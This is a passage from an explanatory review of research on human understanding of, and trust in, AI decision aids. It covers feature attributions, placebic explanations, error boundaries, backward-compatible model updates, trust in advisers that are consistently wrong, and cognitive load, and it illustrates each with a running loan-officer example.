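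The students in the later CoAX study mostly described adding up scores or recalling past cases. But they knew little about the subject, so they may have had no explanation of their own to compare with the AI's. Yang and colleagues tested their theory only on pictures. They expect it to extend to tables and text, but this needs further experiments. A loan officer has firm views about debts and jobs, so he may be more like the people who looked at pictures.

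### New beliefs about the task

An explanation can also change what people believe about the world. If the officer keeps seeing large negative scores for a short time in the job, he may start to see a new job as a greater risk, even when the system is switched off. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) found such changes in two experiments.

In the first, 607 people decided whether to invest money with borrowers who might not pay it back. They saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made ten decisions alone and then 20 with an AI's predictions, which came with feature attributions for some participants. Finally, they judged the first ten borrowers again without help, and the researchers did not point out that these were the same people.

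Seeing predictions alone did not significantly change how participants weighed the traits in the final stage. Participants who had also seen attributions gave competitiveness about 149% more weight than before, and patience about 59% more. The AI relied most on these two traits, and participants had already weighed them in the same direction. The attributions also showed that agreeableness, the trait participants had relied on most, had little effect on the AI's predictions. Participants gave it less weight while the attributions were on the screen, but went back to their earlier weighting afterwards.

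| Share of decisions that earned the most | Alone, before | With the AI | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and attributions | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The attributions made decisions worse largely because participants paid too much attention to competitiveness. When the AI predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, people who saw attributions refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. The AI's prediction already accounted for competitiveness, so these participants effectively counted it twice. In the later reports from CoAX, students often looked mainly at the largest bars, which suggests how this could happen.

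In the second experiment, 153 German property experts estimated apartment prices per square metre. Those who saw attributions changed their beliefs about the effect of each feature by an average of 299 euros, compared with about 166 euros both for those who saw only predictions and for those who had no help. An attribution influenced experts more if it matched their original belief about whether a feature raised or lowered the price. When they were confident in that belief, a matching attribution had about three times as much influence as a conflicting one.

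The experts then priced an apartment in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. Some had earlier seen attributions for Frankfurt and Cologne in which a high share of Green voters in a district added about 652 euros and a low share subtracted about 613, a difference of 1,265 euros. These experts' Chemnitz estimates averaged 6,092 euros for a district with many Green voters and 3,140 for one with few. That gap of 2,952 euros is more than twice the difference in the attributions. Among experts with no help, the gap was only 479 euros.

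The exact size of this effect is uncertain, because each average comes from at most a couple of dozen people and the result for districts with many Green voters was only weakly significant. The new estimates were also not detectably less accurate. Still, the experiment gives good reason to think that people can take a pattern from an explanation and apply it where nobody has checked that it holds. For example, a loan officer who learns a pattern from one bank's system could apply it in his next job.

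### More explanations and more control

If people learn too little from one explanation, it may help to let them ask for more. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 students in Karlsruhe, Germany. The students spent 30 minutes studying an AI that sorted cases into two classes using features labelled only with letters. For any of ten cases, they could request sets of ten counterfactual explanations as often as they liked.

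One group always received counterfactuals made with the same settings. For the second group, the program randomly varied how readily each feature could change and sometimes held a feature fixed. The third group controlled these settings with sliders, so students could ask, for example, what would flip the decision if feature A had to stay the same.

In the test of their mental models, students named the features that affected the outcome, predicted decisions on new cases, and chose which change would reverse a decision. Average scores were 7.7 out of 10 with fixed settings, 7.7 with random settings and 7.4 with sliders, and the differences were not significant. The slider group explored about twice as much as the fixed group, but they found the work more demanding and felt they understood the algorithm less.

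The researchers conclude that control had more effect on how much people explored than on what they learned. This seems reasonable for their simple task, in which only three features mattered. But with about 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group without counterfactuals, so the high scores don't show how much students learned from the counterfactuals.

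The earlier paper *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did include such a comparison. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people watch an AI agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw saliency maps of what the agent was attending to, some saw bars showing how much of each kind of reward it expected from each action, some saw both, and some saw neither. The researchers scored participants' descriptions of how the agent worked and asked them to predict its next action.

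The mental model scores reflected how well people could describe the agent in general. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. But in some situations, that group predicted the agent's next action worse than every other group.

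## How can one tell whether a user has understood an AI system?

Whether people in the strategy game experiment understood the agent depends on whether one goes by their descriptions of it or their predictions.

### Four tests

Researchers mostly use four tests. For the loan officer, they might look like this:

| Test | Question for the officer | What a good result shows | How he could get it without understanding |
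|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "From 1 to 7, how well do you understand how the system decides?" | He feels that he understands | He is sure of a wrong rule |
| Forward simulation | "This man spends 30% of his income on debt, has three years in the job and has missed one payment. Will the system approve him?" | He can predict decisions on cases like these | He relies on a feature that happens to go along with the real one, or guesses the more common decision |
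| Changed input | "The system rejected a woman with eight months in her job. Would it have approved her with twelve?" | He knows how much an input matters | He assumes that any improvement leads to approval |
| Spotting a wrong decision | "The system rejected this man. Here is his file. Should the bank reject him?" | He can correct the system | He knows lending well, or overrides nearly everything |

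A forward simulation score depends heavily on which cases are in the test. If the system rejects 80% of the applicants in the test, the officer can score 80% by always answering "reject". The test is also easier when an attribution is on the screen. People can also pass it with a wrong rule that happens to fit the cases, as some did in the social media experiment.

The system's decision on a changed input is harder to guess if the change is small. With the weights from the previous section, the applicant's total was −7. Four more months in her job would bring it to −3, which is still a rejection, while eight more months instead of four would bring it to +1, an approval. An officer who knows only that a longer time in the job helps would predict approval in both cases and be wrong about the first. If the test contained only large changes, he would appear to understand the weights.

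Spotting wrong decisions is closest to the officer's work, but it is a poor test of whether he understands the system. If the file lists the same debt twice, he can correct the rejection without knowing anything about how the system decides.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-ratings are the easiest of these tests to run, but they have a well-known bias. People think they understand how complex things work in far more depth than they do, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. The two asked participants to rate how well they understood devices and natural phenomena, such as tides. The ratings fell when participants rated themselves again after trying to explain these things, after answering a question that required the knowledge, and after reading an expert's account.

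The illusion is weaker for facts and procedures. People notice at once when they can't name a capital city, but it is much less clear what a complete explanation of the tides would contain. People also tend to mistake knowing the names of a thing's parts for knowing how it works. The loan officer can list debts, time in the job and payment record, and may feel that he understands the system although he does not know how it combines them.

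Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people who had studied an AI's explanations. Their system combined the votes of 100 decision trees to predict a borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with feature attributions. Red cells marked features that raised the predicted risk and blue cells marked those that lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could also load more requests, or make up a borrower and see what the system predicted.

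Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. After exploring the table, they wrote 50 to 100 words on how the system worked, answered eight questions about its predictions, and then saw how many they had got right. After each step, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant they could name the features, 4 meant they knew the features' relative importance, and 7 meant they also knew the effect of each value and how the features interacted.

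| Average self-rating | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing their own account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

After seeing their results, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered the rating they had given after exploring the explanations. They had some reason to, since the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers out of eight and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for random guessing.

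The moderated group's ratings already dropped when they wrote their account, whereas most crowd workers noticed nothing until they saw their results. The crowd workers also spent much less time writing (6.7 minutes, compared with 10.9 for the moderated group). Explaining something to oneself probably exposes gaps in understanding only if the attempt is serious.

The experiment gives good evidence that people's sense of understanding did not hold up when tested, but weaker evidence that the attributions created the illusion of understanding. Crowd workers already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any attributions, and some of the later rise may have come from spending more time with the system. The test was also rather demanding for someone who rated their understanding at 4. Six of the questions required people to place the predicted risk in a band about 20 percentage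 points wide, and a person can know which features matter most and still pick the wrong band.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and they struggled to tell when a pattern in a few requests held more widely. For example, one decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another feature, such as gender, also contributed. The attributions were accurate for each request, but participants mistakenly read them as general rules.

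### What an explanation leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this kind of mistake with 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about something it showed and another about something it left unspecified. To judge the second correctly, they had to recognise that the explanation did not settle it.

For example, the loan officer reads that the system would have approved the applicant if her debt payments had taken 35% of her income. He may conclude that her debts mattered most in the decision, but a counterfactual explanation doesn't show that. By the weights above, the system would also have approved her if she had been in her job for 16 months, even though her time in the job contributes the fewest points.

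The participants found it easier to recognise what an explanation showed than what it left out. They best understood feature importance scores and pictures of the regions in which the model gives each answer. These two kinds of explanation also most often led them to false conclusions about what was left out. Counterfactual explanations and displays of the model's own structure were harder to understand but led to fewer such conclusions.

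Confidence was a useful signal of understanding only when people were asked about what an explanation explicitly showed. People who identified this content correctly were more confident than people who got it wrong. On matters the explanation left unspecified, people who drew false conclusions were more confident than those who saw the explanation's limits. A researcher who asked only about the explicit content, and compared confidence with those answers, would have judged the easiest explanations to be the best.

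Xuan and colleagues used two simple types of model whose workings they could show accurately, so inaccurate explanations can't account for the errors. The ranking of the four kinds is less certain, because each explanation had only one statement of each kind, and some of the difference may come from how hard those particular statements were.

### Explanations with no content

If people can feel that they understand more than an explanation conveys, an explanation that conveys nothing might also give them that feeling. Researchers call such explanations "placebic". The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copy machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make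 copies", which adds no information to the request.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that used a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones and ten placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

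| Out of ten people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The groups are too small for firm conclusions, and Eiband and colleagues did not test the results statistically. People may also simply have chosen the salad because the placebic text said that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is empty, but the claim that the meal was best could still have influenced them, and the people without explanations never saw it. Still, eight of ten people felt they had understood a calculation about which they had learned nothing, which suggests that self-ratings may be a poor measure of understanding.

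A larger experiment separated this feeling from what people had learned. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 Americans choose the ages at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw placebic explanations, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third also saw "actionable" explanations, which contain something people can reuse. For the same scenario, the actionable explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments.

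In a test without explanations, people who had been given actionable explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, those who had been given placebic ones by 3.05, and those who had been given none by 2.87. Actionable explanations were clearly better than placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation was not quite significant for the size of the error (p = 0.073), but it was significant for the bonus people earned by being accurate. People learned no more from placebic explanations than from the answers alone.

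Yet the actionable and placebic groups were about equally satisfied with the AI agent that gave the explanations. Their average ratings were statistically equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though only just (p = 0.048). This result is somewhat less striking because only one of the three satisfaction questions was about the agent's explanations, while the other two asked whether people had enjoyed the agent. When the researchers asked how much the explanations had helped, ratings tended to be higher for the actionable ones, but the results established neither a difference between the groups nor equivalence.

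People who made smaller errors in the test gave higher helpfulness ratings, but the correlation was only 0.32, so the ratings account for about a tenth of the variation in error. An earlier chess experiment fits the same pattern. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people practised puzzles with explanations such as "This move is the most advantageous" or "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers report in their later paper that the second kind led to significantly better test results.

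Placebic explanations don't always persuade people. In the pension experiment, they left people no more satisfied with the practice than no explanation did, which the researchers hadn't expected. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people judged whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers, and fewer of those who saw plausible but unfaithful explanations followed the AI. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. People may accept an empty explanation more easily than one that looks wrong because it gives them nothing to disagree with.

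### Proxy tasks and real decisions

Forward simulation avoids the problems of self-rating, but it makes people study the AI, whereas at work they are trying to decide a case. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) call it a proxy task because it stands in for real decisions. They ran both a proxy task and a decision-making task to see whether the results would agree.

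Both experiments used 24 pictures of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was correct for 75% of the pictures. It explained half of its decisions by showing four meals it had classed as similar, and the other half by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people saw the correct answer and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 65 other people saw the AI's recommendation with the same kinds of explanation and decided for themselves whether the meal's fat content was above the given share.

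| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: AI decisions predicted | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Forward simulation did not reveal a difference between the explanations, but in the real task, people who saw similar meals corrected many more of the AI's errors than people who saw lists of ingredients. Ratings from the real task would have misled a designer, because people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. Their ratings of how well they understood the recommendations did not differ detectably between the two versions. Ratings from the proxy task favoured the similar meals, but Buçinca and colleagues point out that these ratings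 did not predict which version people would prefer when making real decisions.

The proxy task was also a weak test of understanding. Participants could see the true answer, so they could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and predicting that the AI would always be right. They scored 11 percentage points lower than that.

Buçinca and colleagues think the mismatch is mainly due to attention. Nobody can predict the AI's answer from an explanation without reading it, but a person deciding about a meal can glance at the explanation or skip it. An explanation that is easy to work with when read closely may therefore be of little use at a glance, and vice versa. In a small third study, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. This gives the idea some support, because having to talk about the explanations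 may have made them pay closer attention.

The experiments did not measure attention, so this remains a plausible guess. The two tasks also had different participants and slightly different wording, and trust differed by at most a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

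## How do consistent decisions affect trust?

After a few months with the bank's system, the loan officer may trust it mainly because it seems consistent. That could mean several things:

- The system gives the same answer if he enters the same application twice.
- Its errors fall in a group of cases that he can recognise, such as seasonal workers.
- After an update, it still gets right the applications that it got right before.

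Getting the same answer twice is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Suppose an AI system counts only the last month's pay, so it badly underestimates what seasonal workers earn in a year. It will reject the same good applicant every time it processes her file. A changed answer is more informative, because if the system rejects an application and then approves the same one, one of those decisions must be wrong.

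A reviewer can decide which AI decisions to override much more easily when the errors fall in a recognisable group. Suppose the system is wrong about 20 of 100 applicants and the reviewer has time to check 20 files. If the 20 errors are the 20 seasonal workers, the reviewer can check those files and correct every error. If the errors are scattered, 20 files picked at random will contain about four of them, even though the system is equally accurate. It also matters that the system keeps making the same kinds of errors after an update, because the reviewer's knowledge of them then stays valid.

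*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a simple game.

### Learning where a system goes wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. In the study's game, online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with an AI called Marvin, which labelled each object as defective or not. Workers could accept Marvin's label or press a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

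The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players couldn't learn to recognise a defective object. All they could learn from the feedback after each choice was when Marvin made mistakes. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting everything earns 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average, the same as computing everything, so a player has to know when Marvin is wrong to make money.

On average, players came closer to the best possible score with practice, though progress could be uneven. One worker played a version in which Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After a costly mistake, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its answers on small blue ones. She then learned to override those too, but she made another mistake on a small red circle before she began treating all small circles the same way. Like many people in the social media experiment,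 she learned a narrow rule before the general one.

Players earned more when a single description covered all the errors, such as "red squares", than when they needed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, probably because there were more possible rules to consider. But with the number of features fixed, scores rose when the researchers added a condition to a single description, such as changing "red squares" to "small red squares", because the errors became more specific. The longer description is harder to find but covers fewer objects.

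The researchers also made the boundary less reliable. When Marvin was wrong about only 85% or 70% of the objects in the group, and never outside it, players still improved, but with more difficulty. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of those outside it, players hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action.

The payoffs may explain part of this. Outside the group, accepting earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), down from 4. It was still the best choice, but one loss cancelled four gains. A player who had just lost 16 cents on a large blue triangle could easily conclude that Marvin was bad at triangles.

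These results probably overstate how well ordinary users would do. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. Players also had immediate feedback and a button that was never wrong, neither of which a loan officer has.

### When a better system makes the team worse

Suppose the officer has learned that the system misjudges seasonal workers. He works through those 20 files himself, gets them all right, and follows the system on the other 80, so all 100 decisions are correct. The bank then installs an update that is right about 85 applicants instead of 80. It handles seasonal workers well, but it is wrong about 15 people who recently moved house. The officer still checks only the seasonal workers and accepts the system's other decisions, so only 85 of the 100 decisions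 are now correct, even though the system has improved.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested such updates in the same game. Players labelled 150 objects, and after the first 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some players, Marvin still made errors on the same group of objects, but less often. For others, the group shrank, for example from blue squares to small blue squares, so every remaining error was one they already expected. Other players got an update that introduced new errors.

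When the update introduced new errors, players scored lower than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn the boundary. Their scores recovered as they did. Scores went up when the update introduced no new errors.

To measure how well an update preserves what users have learned, the researchers define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

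In the loan example, the old version was right about 80 applicants and the new one is still right about 65 of them, so its score is 65/80, or 81%. An update that adds no new errors scores 100%, even if it fixes none of the old ones.

Ordinary training does not produce high compatibility scores. Bansal and colleagues compared models trained on 200 past cases with versions trained on 5,000. For credit risk, the larger dataset made a standard statistical model (logistic regression) better overall, but its compatibility was 66%, meaning it misjudged a third of the borrowers whom the old version had judged correctly. For predicting deaths in hospital, compatibility was 40%. Most updates probably add less data and change less, but the experiment shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee compatibility.

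The researchers propose adding a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily during training. In tests, developers could at first gain compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but very high compatibility meant losing much more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by tailoring updates to each user. This makes sense because an error matters most to someone who has learned to trust the system on that kind of case.

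### Following an adviser that is always wrong

The players in these games learned their result after each object. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who got such feedback with people who did not.

In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model, and answered again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

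| Experiment | Feedback after each question | Adviser had been right 100% of the time | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: question people were unsure about | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| 2: question people were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: question people were confidently right about | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: question people were confidently right about | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
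| 4: AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

In Experiment 1, 123 students learned after each question which answer was correct. They followed the adviser that had always been right more than the one that had always been wrong. Yet 61% switched to the answer of an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. Some switching was to be expected, because people were very unsure of their answers to the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, but 61% was significantly higher.

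Experiment 2 was the same except that it gave no feedback, and the differences disappeared. Its 128 students were just as likely to follow an adviser that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

Experiment 3 repeated the comparison with 420 students and assigned feedback at random. This time, the last question was the one each person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser with the perfect record and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The difference without feedback was not significant, so it means only that people could not tell the two advisers apart, not that they preferred the bad one.

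Of the people who received feedback on the adviser's record, 67% gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who received none. They had correctly learned from the feedback that the adviser was reliable, but it gave them no sign that this case was an exception. Someone who knows only how often a system is right cannot tell which of its decisions to override.

The experiment also tested whether people needed a conversation to develop this trust. Some students saw only a short message that gave "the correct answer" without any argument. With feedback, 25% followed the messages when earlier ones had always been right, and 6% when earlier ones had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. Conversation was more persuasive overall, but the effect of a good record did not differ significantly between the two formats. People may simply learn whether a signal is worth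 following, as they would with an instrument.

### AI and human advisers

In Experiment 4, 263 adults received advice from either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, always with feedback. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the AI adviser's 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. The gap was already present on the first question, when 83% of people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with the human.

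A perfect record increased trust in the AI much more than trust in human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference.

The researchers called both the human and the AI "an advisor", and participants with a human adviser did no better than chance at guessing which they had, so this result doesn't show a general preference for machines over people. The human advisers were ordinary participants defending an assigned answer, which in about half of the conversations was not the one they had chosen themselves. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount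 Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Jones and colleagues suggest that such explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of being right. An experienced adviser, such as a bank's senior credit analyst, would probably do better than these participants.

The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they see errors, rather than building trust from nothing. In Experiment 1, the share of disagreeing participants who switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer fell from 56% on the first question to 35% on the fourth. The evidence that trust does not also grow is weaker. In Experiment 4, the planned comparison showed no significant rise for an AI with a perfect record, but an unplanned comparison that better accounted for whether the AI was arguing for the truth showed a rise from 74% to 90%.

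### Why an unseen record cannot correct trust

Without feedback, people could still tell good advice from bad to some extent. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, 81% of those who disagreed with the AI in conversation switched when it was right, compared with 48% when it was wrong. But the wrong advice did not make them trust the adviser less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

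Without the correct answers, a person's main evidence about an adviser is how often it agrees with them. Let *a* be the adviser's accuracy and *q* the person's own. If there are two possible answers and the two make their mistakes independently, then:

share of agreement = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*)

The first term covers cases where the person and the adviser are both right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. If the person is right half the time, the formula gives 50% agreement whatever the adviser's accuracy. Jones and colleagues designed their experiments so that each participant had been right about two of the first four questions and every adviser agreed with them on two.

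An expert can learn more from how often a system agrees with them. If a loan officer is right 80% of the time, a system that is right 90% of the time will agree with him on 74% of applications, and one that is right 60% of the time will agree on 56%. He can notice that gap over a few hundred cases, provided he decides each case before seeing the system's answer. These percentages assume that his mistakes and the system's are independent. If they make the same mistakes, he will wrongly take their agreement as a sign that the system is good.

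Jones and colleagues discuss other experiments in which people managed to judge advisers without feedback. In one, the task was to guess the dates of historical events. Someone who doesn't know when the United States adopted its constitution can still see that 1450 is a terrible guess. When a question has only two possible answers, the wrong one rarely looks so implausible, and a fluent argument may make it seem more plausible.

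The bank never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so the system can wrongly reject creditworthy applicants for years while its visible record remains good.

Real AI advice differs from these experiments in ways that could make the effects larger or smaller. The advisers had instructions to persuade, whereas ordinary errors are usually accidental. Participants had only five short conversations with an adviser. They also earned nothing for being right, and people may be more careful when their own money is at stake. Even with feedback, participants who noticed that an adviser was often wrong could not tell whether it was making mistakes or deliberately misleading them.

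### Feeling able to predict a system

If people can't tell whether a system is right, they may rely instead on whether it feels predictable. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this feeling in *Perceived System Predictability*. Users rate six statements on a seven-point scale, and the score is the average rating. The statements cover whether users have seen enough of the system's responses, whether its behaviour follows a consistent pattern, and whether they can tell what it will do (for example, "I can tell which responses the system will likely give").

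The researchers first tried the questionnaire on 200 people, using an imaginary system that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. They varied how many examples people saw and whether the system always gave the same shape the same label. Scores differed clearly between the most and least predictable versions, so predictability affects them in at least some settings.

Another 200 people then studied a real program that judged whether restaurant reviews were positive or negative by adding up a score for each word. The program made consistent mistakes, often misreading negations such as "Wasn't good...", which it labelled as positive. Participants saw 20 of its decisions, half of them wrong, and then predicted its decisions on new sentences.

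For some participants, the researchers added random noise to the word scores, so the same sentence could get different labels. They showed two of the example sentences twice to give people a chance to notice. The noise made people's predictions significantly less accurate, but it had no detectable effect on how predictable they found the program or how much they trusted it. Each noisy version had only 25 participants, so the study could have missed a small effect.

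Across all 200 people, how predictable they found the program was barely correlated with the share of its decisions they predicted correctly (0.05), but was much more closely related to trust (0.56). People found the program more predictable when it highlighted important words in colour than when it showed the same information as bars, but they predicted its decisions no better.

People who feel they can predict the system may be slightly better at doing so. In a statistical model that controlled for trust, time spent and several other factors, people with higher predictability scores did moderately better, while people with higher trust did worse. This result is hard to interpret because the model separates ratings that overlap heavily in practice. A designer with only the questionnaire scores would learn very little about who can actually predict the system.

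Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants formed their own opinion of each review and mistook it for knowledge of the program, which would be another case of the illusion of explanatory depth. People in the first study had no opinion of their own about whether an orange triangle belonged in class A or class B, so they had to rely on what they had seen.

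## How much mental effort does an explanation take?

An explanation can correct a person's idea of a system only if they read it and think about it. The loan officer has to do this while keeping the applicant's circumstances in mind, and he may have many more files to get through that day.

### Working memory and cognitive load theory

In 1956, the psychologist George Miller argued that people can hold about seven items in working memory. Later estimates are lower, and a 2001 review by Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four. What counts as one item, or "chunk", depends on what the person already knows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the letters CIAFBINSA. They are much easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for someone who has heard of these agencies.

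The psychologist John Sweller began developing cognitive load theory in the 1980s to explain why some teaching materials are hard to learn from. The theory separates the demands on working memory by where they come from:

- **Intrinsic load** comes from the task itself, and grows with the number of things a person has to consider together. For example, large debts may be acceptable if the applicant's job is secure, so the officer can't judge one without the other.
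- **Extraneous load** comes from the way the material is presented. If the screen says "F3: −18", the officer has to look up what F3 means before he can think about it.
- **Germane load** is the effort that goes into learning, such as working out which applicants the system tends to misjudge. Sweller later stopped treating this as a separate load and counted it as part of dealing with the task.

According to this theory, designers should remove extraneous load so that people have more capacity for the decision. Reducing load should not be a goal in itself, because the officer's load would be lowest if he never opened the file and approved whatever the system approved.

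### Adding up a five-factor loan score

As before, the bank's system starts from 60% and rejects anyone below 50%. For a new applicant, it subtracts 18 points for debts and 7 for a short time in the job, then adds 5 for the payment record, 9 for savings and 4 for a long credit history. The result is 60 − 18 − 7 + 5 + 9 + 4 = 53, so the system approves the loan. How much the officer has to hold in mind to work this out depends on what he can see.

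| On the screen | What he holds at the hardest moment | Items |
|---|---|---|
| The five contributions | The running total, the number he is adding, the cutoff | 3 |
| A weight for each factor and the applicant's details | The running total, the cutoff, half of a multiplication, the two numbers he is multiplying | 5 |
| Nothing, because the explanation was on the previous page | The five contributions, the starting figure, the cutoff | 7 |

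The second row is harder because he has to calculate each contribution first. If debts take 45% of income and each percentage point subtracts 0.4 points, he might multiply 40 by 0.4 and then have to remember the 16 while he multiplies 5 by 0.4.

Grouping factors into chunks makes the sum easier. If he thinks of the payment record, savings and credit history together as "good with money", they are worth 5 + 9 + 4 = 18 points, which cancels out the debts. That leaves only the 7 points for the new job to subtract, and 60 − 7 = 53.

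All this work only reproduces the decision already shown at the top of the screen. To judge whether that decision is right, he also has to keep the applicant's file in mind.

### Measuring load

Researchers can't see how many items a person is holding, so they have to infer the load from something else.

The simplest way to measure the mental effort an explanation takes is to ask people to rate it. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It is easy to use, but people differ in what they call "high" effort, and someone who has seen only one version of a screen has nothing to compare it with. The overall score can also rise because people are annoyed, even if the task takes up no more working memory.

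Reading time doesn't depend on people's opinions, but it is ambiguous. People may read slowly because they are confused or because they are thinking carefully about the case, and they may read quickly because they understood at once or because they gave up.

Researchers can also add a second task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. If people respond to the tone more slowly while reading one explanation than another, the first explanation probably leaves them less spare mental capacity. Of the three measures, this is the closest to what the theory means by load, but listening for tones also takes capacity and may change how people read.

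*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) reviewed the literature and found 17 relevant publications. Only five had tested how AI explanations affect cognitive load, and most of the others discussed it only in theory.

### New concepts slow readers down

Lage and colleagues tested what makes an explanation hard to read. They wrote sets of rules by hand for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on anything they already knew. The rules varied in length, in the number of newly defined concepts and in how often the same condition appeared. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked whether one was consistent with the rules, or judged whether a change in the input would change the answer.

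New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, consistently across the three tasks and for both food and medicine. For the loan officer, a new concept might be "thin file", which the bank defines as a credit history of under two years or fewer than three accounts. The bank can then write rules such as "reject if thin file and debts above 40%" instead of repeating the full definition each time.

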